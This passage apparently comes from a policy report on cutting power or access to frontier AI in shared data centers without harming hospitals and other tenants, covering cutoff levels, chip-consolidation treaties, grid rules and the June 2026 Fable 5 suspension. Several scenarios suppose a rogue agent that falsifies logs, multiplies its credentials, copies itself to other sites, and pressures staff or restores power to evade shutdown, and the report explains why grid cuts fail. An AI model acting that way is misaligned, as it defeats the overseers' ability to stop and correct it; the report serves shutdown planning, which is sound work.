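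| Mixed hall | Rack group | 6 MW | 1 MW | 17% | Up to 1 MW |
| Hosting moved out | Site | 90 MW | 85 MW | 94% | None |
| Hosting moved out | Hall | 15 MW | 10 MW | 67% | None |
| Hosting moved out | Rack group | 6 MW | 1 MW | 17% | None |

In the mixed hall, using a rack-group cut instead of a site cut reduces the bystander load from 95 MW to 1 MW. Moving the hosting out of the hall reduces the bystander share much less. If another 10 MW of AI work fills the empty space, bystanders again make up 80 percent of the load lost in a hall cut, as they did when the hospital was there. But the hall switch is far easier to justify, because the hospital's records stay online when it is used.

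Megawatts are a poor measure of harm because they tend to understate the harm to ordinary tenants, whose racks use little power. If the hospital group's records fill three ordinary racks, those racks draw about 30 kilowatts, or 0.03 percent of the site's power. They could easily be part of the 1 MW of bystander load that makes the rack-group cut look almost harmless. In that case, turning off the 6 MW group would probably do more damage than turning off a 15 MW hall that held only AI.

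Bystander load also doesn't measure how long each tenant would be down. Officials would do better to start with the register of critical services, sorted by which cut would stop them, and use megawatts only to compare the rest.

### When nobody is sure where the system is

The example assumed that the operator knew the target was in those 50 racks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the idea of an off switch, which assumes that people can recognize the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

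There are good reasons to doubt the second step, because the map of where a system runs may come from a company that the system is deceiving. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent that feeds its owner false logs also creates so many credentials that no complete list of its access exists. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Chip tracking alone wouldn't fill the gap. Location checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s, as Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, but they show where a chip is, not what it is doing.

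The objection is strongest against the narrowest controls. Using a rack switch requires the operator to know which racks to stop, while using a hall switch requires knowing only which hall. Poor information is therefore a reason to keep the broader controls ready, but it doesn't make the narrow ones pointless.

Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the 6 MW group contains the entire target. Cutting the group first, and the whole mixed hall only if that fails, would shut off an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 MW of bystander load, compared with 20 MW for cutting the hall immediately. At 50 percent confidence, the average would be 10.5 MW. Cutting the group first lowers the average at any confidence above zero, as long as the operator can tell if that cut has failed and the hall switch still works at that point.

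If operators are 80 percent confident that a partial shutdown will work, one attempt in five will fail and leave the danger running while people check the result. The attempt may also alert the agent. A ten-minute delay might be acceptable when an agent is extorting money over several weeks, but it would be reckless when an agent is copying itself to other companies' machines.

In that second case, it makes sense to start with the network, although it is low in the table. The operator closes the outside connections of every segment where the target might be, which stops further copying and erases nothing. The operator then looks for the right racks. Other tenants in those segments lose their outside connections during the search, so this works much better if the hospital has its own segment. If the search takes too long or turns up contradictory evidence, the operator turns off the hall.

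The plan should specify in advance how long to wait and what evidence would justify going further, because the people on duty will have bad information and the system itself may be pressuring them. It should also cover the possibility that the agent has already copied itself to other companies' computers, in which case even the main switch would stop only the copies in the building. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible.

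## Housing frontier AI in separate buildings and sites

If frontier AI has its own building, an operator who can't tell which racks a dangerous system is using can turn off the whole building without interrupting services housed elsewhere, such as a hospital's records system. Several researchers have proposed separate facilities for AI chips, but mostly so that inspectors could find the chips, thieves couldn't reach them, or a rival state could attack them without hitting a city. A site that serves one of these purposes may do little to keep hospital systems running during an AI shutdown.

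### MIRI's plan for consolidating AI chips

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe MIRI's earlier proposal for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology the world would need to halt frontier AI on demand. The halt would be international and might last decades, so it is a much bigger undertaking than stopping one system in one building, but both require knowing where the chips are. Barnett and Scher list emergency response plans among the subjects that still need research.

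MIRI followed this in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. Since neither country would trust the other to comply, inspectors would have to monitor how the chips are used, so Article V requires the chips to be gathered in places where inspectors can do this.

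The article applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or work together on a job. The threshold is low enough that one of the 72-chip racks that fill the newest AI campuses exceeds it, and so do three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest known campus has roughly 92,000 times their computing power.

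Each country would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters and put them in facilities declared to the coalition's technical body. The text suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If a country had too many facilities to monitor, the technical body could tell it to consolidate further.

The rule about other hardware is much softer. In the declared facilities, countries would only "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips together with other computers, unless those computers are "ancillary", which presumably means the ordinary processors, storage and network equipment that AI chips need to work. MIRI explains in its commentary that other computers in the building might make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. It compares the rule to START I, the 1991 arms treaty, which barred the two superpowers from keeping long-range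 missiles at space-launch sites. But it calls separation "not strictly necessary" and grants that it may cause more inconvenience than inspecting a mixed site would.

Under the commentary's proposal, large data centers could also stay where they are, in private hands, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Only the smaller clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely. A frontier model could therefore keep running beside a payments processor in a large data center. About ten chips were enough to run one copy of some of the best models of 2024, so a single copy could fall below the threshold and stay in any building.

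The rule could also create new bystanders. For example, a hospital that reads scans on three eight-chip H100 servers in its basement has 24 chips, which count as a covered cluster. The hospital would have to move them, probably into a facility full of other companies' AI chips, where an emergency shutdown could stop the scan reading. The treaty allows exceptions for medical technology in its limits on training, but not in the article on where chips must go. Article V classifies machines by chip type, which makes sense for inspectors, but protecting bystanders requires separating frontier AI from critical services, including those that use AI chips.

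MIRI also has shutdowns in mind, noting in its commentary that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A version on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It has "destroy" where the treaty document has "disable", a change that would matter greatly to anyone with servers in the same hall. The two versions also differ on whether other treaties might treat AI data centers as military facilities or forbid treating them that way.

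Neither version requires sites far from cities. One reason MIRI gives is that data centers "can likely be shut down without much collateral damage". That may well be true for people who live nearby, but it is too optimistic for the tenants of a mixed site, judging by the fire in Daejeon. South Korean agencies waited weeks for systems that the fire had not touched.

### Remote sites and guarded sites

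In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments put large AI data centers far from large cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't endanger a city. They expect great powers to stop one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The sabotage would start with spying and hacking, and in an extreme case might end with missiles. The recommendation follows a Cold War policy known as city avoidance, under which the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities.

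Building a data center far from town protects its neighbors from a missile strike, but in a shutdown without missiles, what else is in the building matters far more than its location. If a desert campus also stored hospital records, shutting it down would take those records offline, even though the campus followed the advice to build far away. An operator could turn off an AI-only building in the middle of Chicago without stopping anyone else's servers.

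Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using separate sites for a third purpose, which is to make frontier training more secure and legitimate. The United States and its allies could run a joint project with companies and carry out the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded facilities. He argues that this would be more secure than a project run by a technology company and more legitimate than one run by a single country. He thinks one training run could need 5 GW and tens of millions of H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100) by 2030. Few hospitals would share a site like that even without the plan. The plan would do less to separate inference, which is where AI most often shares sites with other services.

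*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives older advice that comes closest to sparing bystanders. It warns against deploying AI where turning it off would be extremely damaging, such as in critical infrastructure. This advice concerns who should depend on an AI system rather than where the system is housed, and a hospital can depend on a model that runs a thousand miles away.

### The largest campuses of 2026

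Companies have already built huge AI campuses without any treaty. They want as many chips as possible in one place, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Some of these sites have only one customer. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion data center program, starting in Texas and New York, and described the facilities as "custom built for Anthropic".

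The table shows the three largest known campuses, using Epoch AI's latest estimates of the power available for computing. About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Campus | Power for computing | Owner of the chips | Companies using them | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor | Largely gas turbines in Mississippi |
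| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | Grid, with backup generators |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | Grid and on-site gas |

Three companies use the chips at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and all three compete to sell AI. If officials turned off the campus to stop one company's model, they would stop its competitors' models too. The bystander load could therefore be hundreds of megawatts, even if no bank or hospital had servers there.

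New Carlisle has one AI customer and many buildings. The campus covers 1,200 acres, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 18 buildings in operation, averaging about 58 MW each. A switch for one building would stop under 6 percent of the campus, but whoever used it would need to know which building to shut down.

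A shutdown order at Abilene might have to pass through several companies. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* names Crusoe as the developer and operator, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. OpenAI and Microsoft, which are rivals in AI, will thus have neighboring sites with the same developer, and the sites may share infrastructure.

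Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, comes next at 676 MW. It is the most likely of the four to have kept some ordinary computing, because Meta converted it from a conventional data center that already had about 319 MW, according to GlobeSt.

It is hard to tell whether any of these campuses also hosts general cloud services. Epoch AI names only AI companies as users of the three in the table, but its *Methodology* explains that it counts only specialized AI chips, so a hall of ordinary servers on the same campus wouldn't appear in its figures. Amazon and Oracle both sell general cloud hosting, and could move other customers into a spare hall without any change visible in satellite images. The campuses are evidence that companies will build sites mainly for AI when it suits them, but not that anyone has promised to keep critical services out.

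### What a separate building still shares

A campus might house frontier AI in one building and a hospital group's records in the building next door. An operator can turn off the AI building at its own switchboard. If that fails, the next step might be the substation, the yard of transformers and switches that connects the campus to the grid. If one substation feeds both buildings, opening its main switch stops both. Builders can avoid this by giving the AI buildings their own substation. At New Carlisle, for example, Epoch AI saw the foundations of a substation at the site of the next 14 buildings.

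The equipment that powers a campus can also be far from it. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the turbines for Colossus 2 are at a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and send electricity to the campus over medium-voltage lines. A map of the campus alone would omit these turbines.

Cooling is easier to overlook. A central plant may send chilled water to several buildings, and servers can overheat within minutes if the pumps stop. An operator who shuts down that plant along with the AI would soon lose the hospital's servers too, even though they still had power.

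The network has a similar weak point, since the two buildings may use different internet carriers whose fiber-optic cables run through the same trench. Cutting every cable at the campus fence would isolate the AI quickly, but it would also stop doctors from opening the hospital's patient records, just as turning off the server would.

The buildings also share systems located off the campus, such as the identity system that checks who is logging in and what they may do. If a dangerous agent has stolen administrators' passwords, the operator may have to suspend every administrator's account, including those of the people who look after the hospital's servers. The buildings can also share a control plane, the software used to manage their servers. They would still share both systems if the AI building were fifty miles away.

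The two buildings may also share technicians, guards and a shift manager. If the campus has to evacuate, nobody is left to restart the hospital's equipment. An agent that can deceive or threaten the shift manager can influence how both buildings are run.

### From a separate hall to a separate site

Physical separation is therefore a matter of degree. Each arrangement in the table keeps the protections of those above it and adds more.

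| Arrangement | What frontier AI still shares with critical services | What the critical services can now survive |
|---|---|---|
| Own hall | The building's main power, cooling and network connections, plus everything below | A shutdown of the whole AI hall |
| Own building | Campus substation, water, fiber and staff, plus everything below | A main switch, a fire or an evacuation in the AI building |
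| Own site | Regional grid and long-distance fiber, and often logins and control plane | A shutdown, blockade or attack that affects the entire AI campus |
| Own site, with its own power, network, logins and control plane | Public internet and fuel supplies | A freeze of the AI's accounts or control plane, or a stop at its power plant |

A separate hall helps only if its own cutoffs work. If they don't, the operator has to use the building's main switch, which also cuts off the hospital. A separate building avoids this problem and makes crude shutdown methods acceptable. Firefighters like those in the Gulf can't be expected to know which tenant is in which row, but if a building contains only AI, they can turn everything off without cutting off a bank.

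A separate site mainly helps when an emergency affects a whole campus. The emergency could be an attack, a police cordon, or a decision to cut every cable because nobody trusts the building-level controls anymore.

The last arrangement combines several changes that an operator could make separately. For instance, frontier AI could have its own control plane and logins but still share a building with other tenants. In an outage like the one in Virginia, this would protect the other tenants better than moving the AI to another state and running it with the same software.

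Private power is becoming common. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. That is about 11 times the electrical power for computing at the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, though companies may never build much of the planned capacity. A site with its own power plant doesn't share its supply with any hospital, but the power company can't stop the site by disconnecting it from the grid.

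Physical separation limits the harm that people cause when they shut down an AI agent, but it doesn't contain the agent. An agent on its own campus with an ordinary internet connection can break into a hospital's systems as easily, or almost as easily, as one in the room next to them. Operators still need network controls like those used in shared buildings to limit what the agent does before they stop it.

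### One large site or many small ones

One objection to housing frontier AI in a few places is that it creates single points of failure and tempting targets. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his coauthors make this argument against a secret government project in a desert compound, which satellites could easily see and a rival could strike before it was finished. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

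These authors, though, partly intend the vulnerability, because a threat of sabotage deters nobody if the target is safe from it. MIRI also wants chips that other countries could disable. A company whose business depends on an AI service would see the same vulnerability as a reason to buy from someone else.

Much of the objection disappears if the aim is only to protect bystanders, because AI can be kept apart from other computing without being concentrated at a few sites. MIRI needs few sites because inspectors have to visit them, but protecting a hospital only requires that the AI be in a different building. A company that uses 1,000 MW for inference could build one campus or put 50 MW in each of twenty AI-only buildings in different towns. Either way, no hospital servers would be in the AI buildings, but with twenty buildings, a fire in one would stop only 5 percent of the company's inference.

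Spreading a model across twenty buildings makes it harder to stop everywhere. Officials would have to reach all twenty, and missing one would leave thousands of copies running. The company would also have to guard twenty places instead of one. For inference, spreading out still looks better, since an emergency may involve only one customer or one town. Companies have less choice with large training runs because the chips have to exchange results so quickly.

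If AI makes a building more attractive to attackers, moving the AI elsewhere also makes the remaining tenants safer. This matters most in war, when the law imposes separate duties to keep civilian and military objects apart.

### Distance from users and data

The other common objection is that inference has to be near the people and data it serves. The delay added by distance hardly matters to people. The objection is stronger for data, because an agent may query a database hundreds of times during a task and wait for each reply before sending the next query.

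A remote site is fast enough for most AI work, and an AI-only building in the same metropolitan area is fast enough for nearly all the rest. A round trip between Texas and New York takes about 25 milliseconds, so an agent that made 1,000 queries in a row would spend 25 seconds waiting for signals to travel. That delay hardly matters in an hour of programming, but it would annoy a customer waiting for a refund. Between buildings in the same metropolitan area, a round trip takes around one millisecond, which would reduce the delay to about one second.

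Laws that keep data in a country can limit the choice of sites more than connection speed does. A bank in the United Arab Emirates might not be allowed to send its records to an AI campus in Texas, but it could still use an AI-only building in Abu Dhabi, if there were one. MIRI points out that working with chips in another building is already normal.

Time is a harder problem. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that consolidation could take longer than finding the chips, because countries might have to build new data center space first. Amazon needed seven months to get the first seven buildings at New Carlisle running, according to DataCenterNews, and the treaty would allow 120 days. Nobody could separate tenants this way once an emergency had begun. It is easiest to do before a site opens, when the operator can still choose which customers go in which building. Whether operators would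 accept the lost flexibility depends partly on price.

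## Cutting electrical power to part of a site

Giving frontier AI its own hall or building helps in an emergency only if somebody can cut the power there and nowhere else. This is difficult because engineers design data centers so that the power never goes off.

### From the power line to the rack

Electricity usually reaches a large data center over a high-voltage transmission line. A substation on or near the campus lowers the voltage, and switchgear (cabinets of large circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings. In each building, transformers lower the voltage again and feed the main switchboards. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over almost instantly if the incoming power fails. Distribution units split its output among rows of racks, and power strips in each rack feed the servers.

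Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, typically connect at or just above the main switchboard. When the grid fails, they start automatically and power the building, usually in less than a minute. The batteries only have to cover that gap, so most hold enough energy for a few minutes. A 25 MW hall would need about 2 megawatt-hours to run for five minutes.

An operator can open a breaker at any of these points. The table shows a typical layout, though real ones vary a good deal.

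| Where the operator cuts | What is downstream | What may keep the servers running |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | The campus, and sometimes its neighbors | Batteries, then generators |
| Campus switchgear | One building, or a large part of it | Batteries, then generators |
| Main switchboard | One or more halls | Batteries for a few minutes, or a second feed |
| UPS output | All or part of a hall | A second feed or a spare UPS |
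| Distribution unit | One or more rows | A second feed |
| Rack power strip | One rack | The rack's other strip, or batteries inside the rack |

Many data centers have two complete power paths, and each server has a power supply on both. Either path can carry the whole load, so someone who opens a breaker on one path and forgets the other will set off alarms but leave the servers running. Some buildings also have a spare UPS that automatically powers any hall whose own supply fails, and it will do the same for a hall that was cut off deliberately.

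Turning off one hall therefore takes several steps. The operator first blocks the generators and any spare UPS from feeding the hall, then opens the breakers on both power paths downstream of the batteries. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, a cruder control that firefighters can press to disconnect all the equipment in the room, including the batteries. It is probably the closest existing equivalent to a hall switch. Operators tend to dislike these buttons because people press them by accident, and some of the buttons also turn off the room's cooling.

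### Why cutting the grid connection may stop nothing

The first two rows of the table list the only power cuts a government could make from outside the site, through the power company, but these are also the only cuts during which backup power would keep the equipment running.

Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" in their white paper on unplugging AI. They identify five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The law gets most of the attention. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as primarily legal, since a court order might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first. But even if Congress gave an official full authority to disconnect a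 campus, its backup generators would still start when the grid power was cut.

The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, has had several such incidents. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental agency, which Gottlieb cites in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Losing the substation was close to what would happen if a power company cut the supply under a shutdown order, and the servers had electricity throughout.

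On July 22, 2026, a power line in the same region failed, and about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup power, as Wharton (2026) reported in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM. The data centers' own equipment made the switch automatically, probably in response to the change in voltage.

Data centers commonly store enough diesel to run their generators for a day or two, and trucks can bring more. If an official cut the grid connection at noon on Monday, the site might keep running until Wednesday, or longer if the police didn't turn the trucks away. Colgan and colleagues warn that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. Two days of diesel would give the agent much more time to do that.

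Some AI sites, however, have less backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* post explains that reliable grid power at its Fairwater site in Atlanta lets the company do without generators, UPS systems and second power feeds for its GPUs. Cutting the grid connection there should stop the GPUs almost at once. Companies can tolerate a power loss during training because a run can resume from its last save, and to some extent during inference because other sites can take over the requests. Officials would need to know which sites are built this way, and even halls on the same campus can differ.

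The firefighters in the Gulf avoided this problem because they were next to the generators and could turn them off along with the building's main supply.

### Rules for disconnecting data centers in a grid emergency

Governments and grid operators have begun to write rules for quickly disconnecting data centers from the grid, though to manage electricity shortages rather than AI emergencies. On the hottest and coldest days there may not be enough electricity for everyone, and officials would rather disconnect a data center than a neighborhood.

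Texas acted first, partly because of a winter blackout in 2021 in which dozens of people died. Its lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law calls for standards for emergencies in which utilities must disconnect big users, according to Levy's *US Grids Shift Strategy Under Data Center Strain*, an Associated Press report. It applies to sites that draw at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets their utility cut their demand when ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has to order blackouts to save the grid. ERCOT can also direct large sites with backup generators to use them or reduce demand, after "reasonable notice". Under a separate voluntary program, ERCOT would pay large users to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. The law left the detailed rules to the state's utility regulators.

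PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. In August 2026, it proposed making data centers switch to backup generators when supply gets dangerously low, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. PJM would notify the utilities, which would reduce or transfer the demand of data centers and other large users before any household lost power. PJM says it has no authority to cut off these sites itself and would need each state's cooperation.

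The federal government took a similar approach during a heatwave in July 2026, when the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on backup generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

None of these measures requires a data center to stop computing. A campus can comply by running entirely on diesel, and environmental groups object to PJM's plan for that reason, according to News From The States. If officials used the same procedure against a dangerous AI, the operator could comply by moving it to a more independent power supply.

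The thresholds don't fit either, because they are based on a site's importance to the grid. The 75 MW threshold is more than three times the average size of CoreWeave's data centers. An agent could run on a single rack, far below any threshold a grid operator would care about.

Still, the rules would be of some use. The Texas law requires a working way to cut a large site's demand from outside the site, and utilities will need to know whom to call at each one. PJM has also proposed a registry of data centers' locations and power consumption, which would help officials find the right campus but not the right hall or tenant.

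Grid rules also have to allow for differences between sites. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Levy that some data centers can't switch to backup power as easily or quickly as others. Operators said they had not expected to use their generators to help the grid. An emergency plan for AI would have to allow for the same differences, so planners would need to know beforehand how easily and quickly each building can switch.

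### Reducing power by slowing some jobs

A data center can also help the grid by doing less work. This is closer to a selective shutdown, because the operator has to choose which jobs to slow down and which to protect.

In the best-known trial, the start-up Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and others on a cluster of 256 GPUs in Phoenix in 2025. Besides making the two-step cut in a simulated emergency, the cluster kept its power use 25 percent lower for three hours. The software sorted jobs into four classes according to how much delay their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest class had to run at full speed, while jobs in the other three could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed. The software slowed or paused these flexible jobs until the cluster met its power target.

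The trial showed that software can protect some jobs and hold back others on the same cluster for hours. But it used 256 GPUs, which would fill fewer than four racks in a new AI campus.

Companies have since promised much larger cuts. OpenAI has pledged to reduce demand by up to a gigawatt at a campus it plans in Effingham County, Georgia, when the grid needs relief (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). The company says it will agree with utilities on how much demand each campus can cut, how quickly and for how long. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for a planned data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It would delay non-urgent tasks there when the grid is under stress. Important details of that contract are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge what it is worth.

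The companies made these promises about campuses that did not yet exist, so they are weaker evidence than the small trial, but they do suggest that attitudes are changing. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that a rival company had been defending the "five nines" a year earlier, but that he doesn't think anybody does so now. The standard requires a data center to be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An operator that has given up that standard for some of its work already has a list of the jobs it can interrupt.

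The priority list that grid programs use may be the wrong one for an emergency. These programs slow work that can wait, such as training and large overnight jobs, and protect work that customers are waiting for. A dangerous agent is probably doing live inference for a paying customer, so it would be among the protected jobs. Users also assign the priority labels, and a user who had lost control of an agent, or was being deceived by one, might well have labeled it essential.

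An operator could reuse most of the existing system by adding a second label to each job. The first label would record how much delay the job can tolerate, and the second would record the harm that stopping it would cause, with evidence that someone had checked. The operator would also need a command that completely stops a chosen job regardless of its labels. A hospital's scan reader and the agent would both be protected in a heatwave, but only the scan reader would be protected in an AI emergency.

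### When a large load disappears at once

Suddenly cutting power to a very large site can disrupt the wider grid. A grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use at each moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the power stations briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise until operators or automatic controls correct them.

In July 2024, an equipment failure on a single power line in Northern Virginia led 60 data centers, drawing a combined 1,500 MW, to switch to their backup generators. PJM and Dominion, the local utility, had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts, according to Quartz (2026), which cites an incident report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The data centers' protective equipment worked as intended. Such equipment commonly counts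 dips in the supply voltage and, if several come close together, switches the site to backup until someone switches it back. The risk of blackouts arose because so many nearby sites switched at the same time.

The larger event in July 2026 had two stages. Dominion's preliminary investigation, as reported by the American Public Power Association, found that the first data centers to switch took 2,970 MW off the grid. Voltage rose, which caused a second group to switch. Judging by PJM's total, the second group accounted for roughly 800 MW. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors picked up disturbances as far away as Chicago.

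The second stage matters to anyone planning a shutdown because abruptly disconnecting one campus could push neighboring data centers onto their generators, including some with hospitals and banks as tenants. Those sites should keep running, but they would lose a layer of protection because of an unrelated emergency.

The grid coped both times, though, and PJM reported no significant reliability impacts from the 2026 event. Shutting down one 25 MW hall shouldn't worry a grid operator, since that is less than 2 percent of the load lost in 2024. Shutting down a whole campus could be a concern, because Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, is nearly as large as the 2024 loss, and Fairwater Wisconsin would exceed it in 2028 if it grows as Epoch AI projects. An order to stop one model at several campuses in the same region could cut even more load.

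In response, PJM (2026) proposed in September that new and existing data centers should have to "ride through" ordinary disturbances, which means staying connected while the grid clears a fault. NERC is still developing its own guidance and standards. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory ride-through rules to come quickly.

Ride-through rules deal with accidental disconnections. Limits on a site's ramp rate, the speed at which it changes its demand, are more relevant to a deliberate shutdown. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, told PJM it was concerned that PJM's terms of service include no ramp-rate or ride-through requirements for large loads.

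A site with its own power plant can't disturb the grid in this way, but a sudden drop in demand may cause it a worse problem. If 600 MW of servers stop at once on a private 1,200 MW system, the site's own turbines have to absorb a change that a grid serving millions of people would spread across thousands of machines. The turbines may shut down to protect themselves, which would leave the halls that the operator meant to keep running with only the power their batteries could supply.

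Ordinary AI work already strains this equipment. An unnamed source told Fortune (2026) that gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks and that the site added batteries to smooth swings in demand. An executive at UL Solutions, which tests equipment, told Fortune that worn or cracked devices can cause electrical arcs that might damage AI chips.

### A power system that can stop one hall

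In a building with four halls, one of which holds only frontier AI, a designer would make that hall easy to stop by giving it two dedicated feeds, each with a breaker downstream of the UPS batteries. The same control would also have to cut power through the bypass that carries electricity around the UPS during maintenance. Cooling pumps, network equipment, fire alarms and door locks that the other halls need would get their power from other feeds.

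Backup power also has to be separable by hall. If all four halls share a bank of generators, the operator can't turn it off to cut power to the AI hall, because the other three may need it during the emergency. Each hall therefore needs its own breaker on the generator side and its own batteries, and the spare UPS must not pick up the AI hall after a deliberate cut. Electricians already padlock breakers open while colleagues work on a circuit, so that nobody restores the power by mistake. The same padlock would stop an AI agent from restoring power if it controls the building's software but can't physically remove the lock.

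Shared backup is popular because one spare UPS that can back up any of four halls costs less than four spares. Separating the AI hall's backup loses some of that saving and makes the hall somewhat less reliable in normal operation. That may be acceptable for training, but much less so for a popular inference service.

For larger shutdowns, the operator and the utility need to agree in advance on a staged ramp-down. A campus the size of Colossus 2 could go down in roughly six minutes, in steps of about 100 MW taken thirty seconds apart. The first step can be the hall where the operator thinks the dangerous system is running, so staging the shutdown needn't delay stopping that system. If nobody knows which hall that is, the operator can close the network connections first and then ramp down the servers. Large batteries with room to charge could also absorb some of the electricity the servers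 stop using, which would let the servers stop faster than the campus's demand on the grid falls.

The best time to ask for all this is before a site connects to the grid. PJM has proposed studying new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Engineers in such a review could examine how a campus would shut down as well as how much power it would draw.

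Before a data center opens, its builders normally cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. On the same day, they could also cut power to one hall and check that it stays off while the other three keep running.

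## When critical services use the AI itself, or copies run elsewhere

Suppose a campus has frontier AI in its own building, and using the hall switch there leaves a hospital group's servers next door running. The shutdown may still harm the hospital if its staff use the AI in their work, because their requests will go unanswered no matter where the hospital keeps its records. A separate building also does little good if the dangerous system has obtained computing power somewhere else.

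### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case to a government shutdown of a frontier model came in June 2026, and it did not involve cutting power. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

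At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. devtake's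 *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for its customers and didn't know when it would return.

On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first, for US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about two and a half weeks, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer.

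The bystander load was zero in megawatts, because the chips could go on running other models, but every American user was a bystander. Anthropic had no control that stopped only foreign users, much like an operator whose building has only a main switch. The exemption two weeks later was easier to apply because it covered particular organizations, and a company can recognize an organization's account far more easily than a person's nationality. If a list of critical users had already existed, the government might have exempted them on the first night.

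The damage seems to have been modest. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its latest model apart from the two in the order. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model, although Anthropic's posts don't give figures for how many did. At least one customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

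But the models had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or banks could have built anything important on them. Stopping a model they had relied on for a year would be a much harder test.

### How far critical services depend on frontier models

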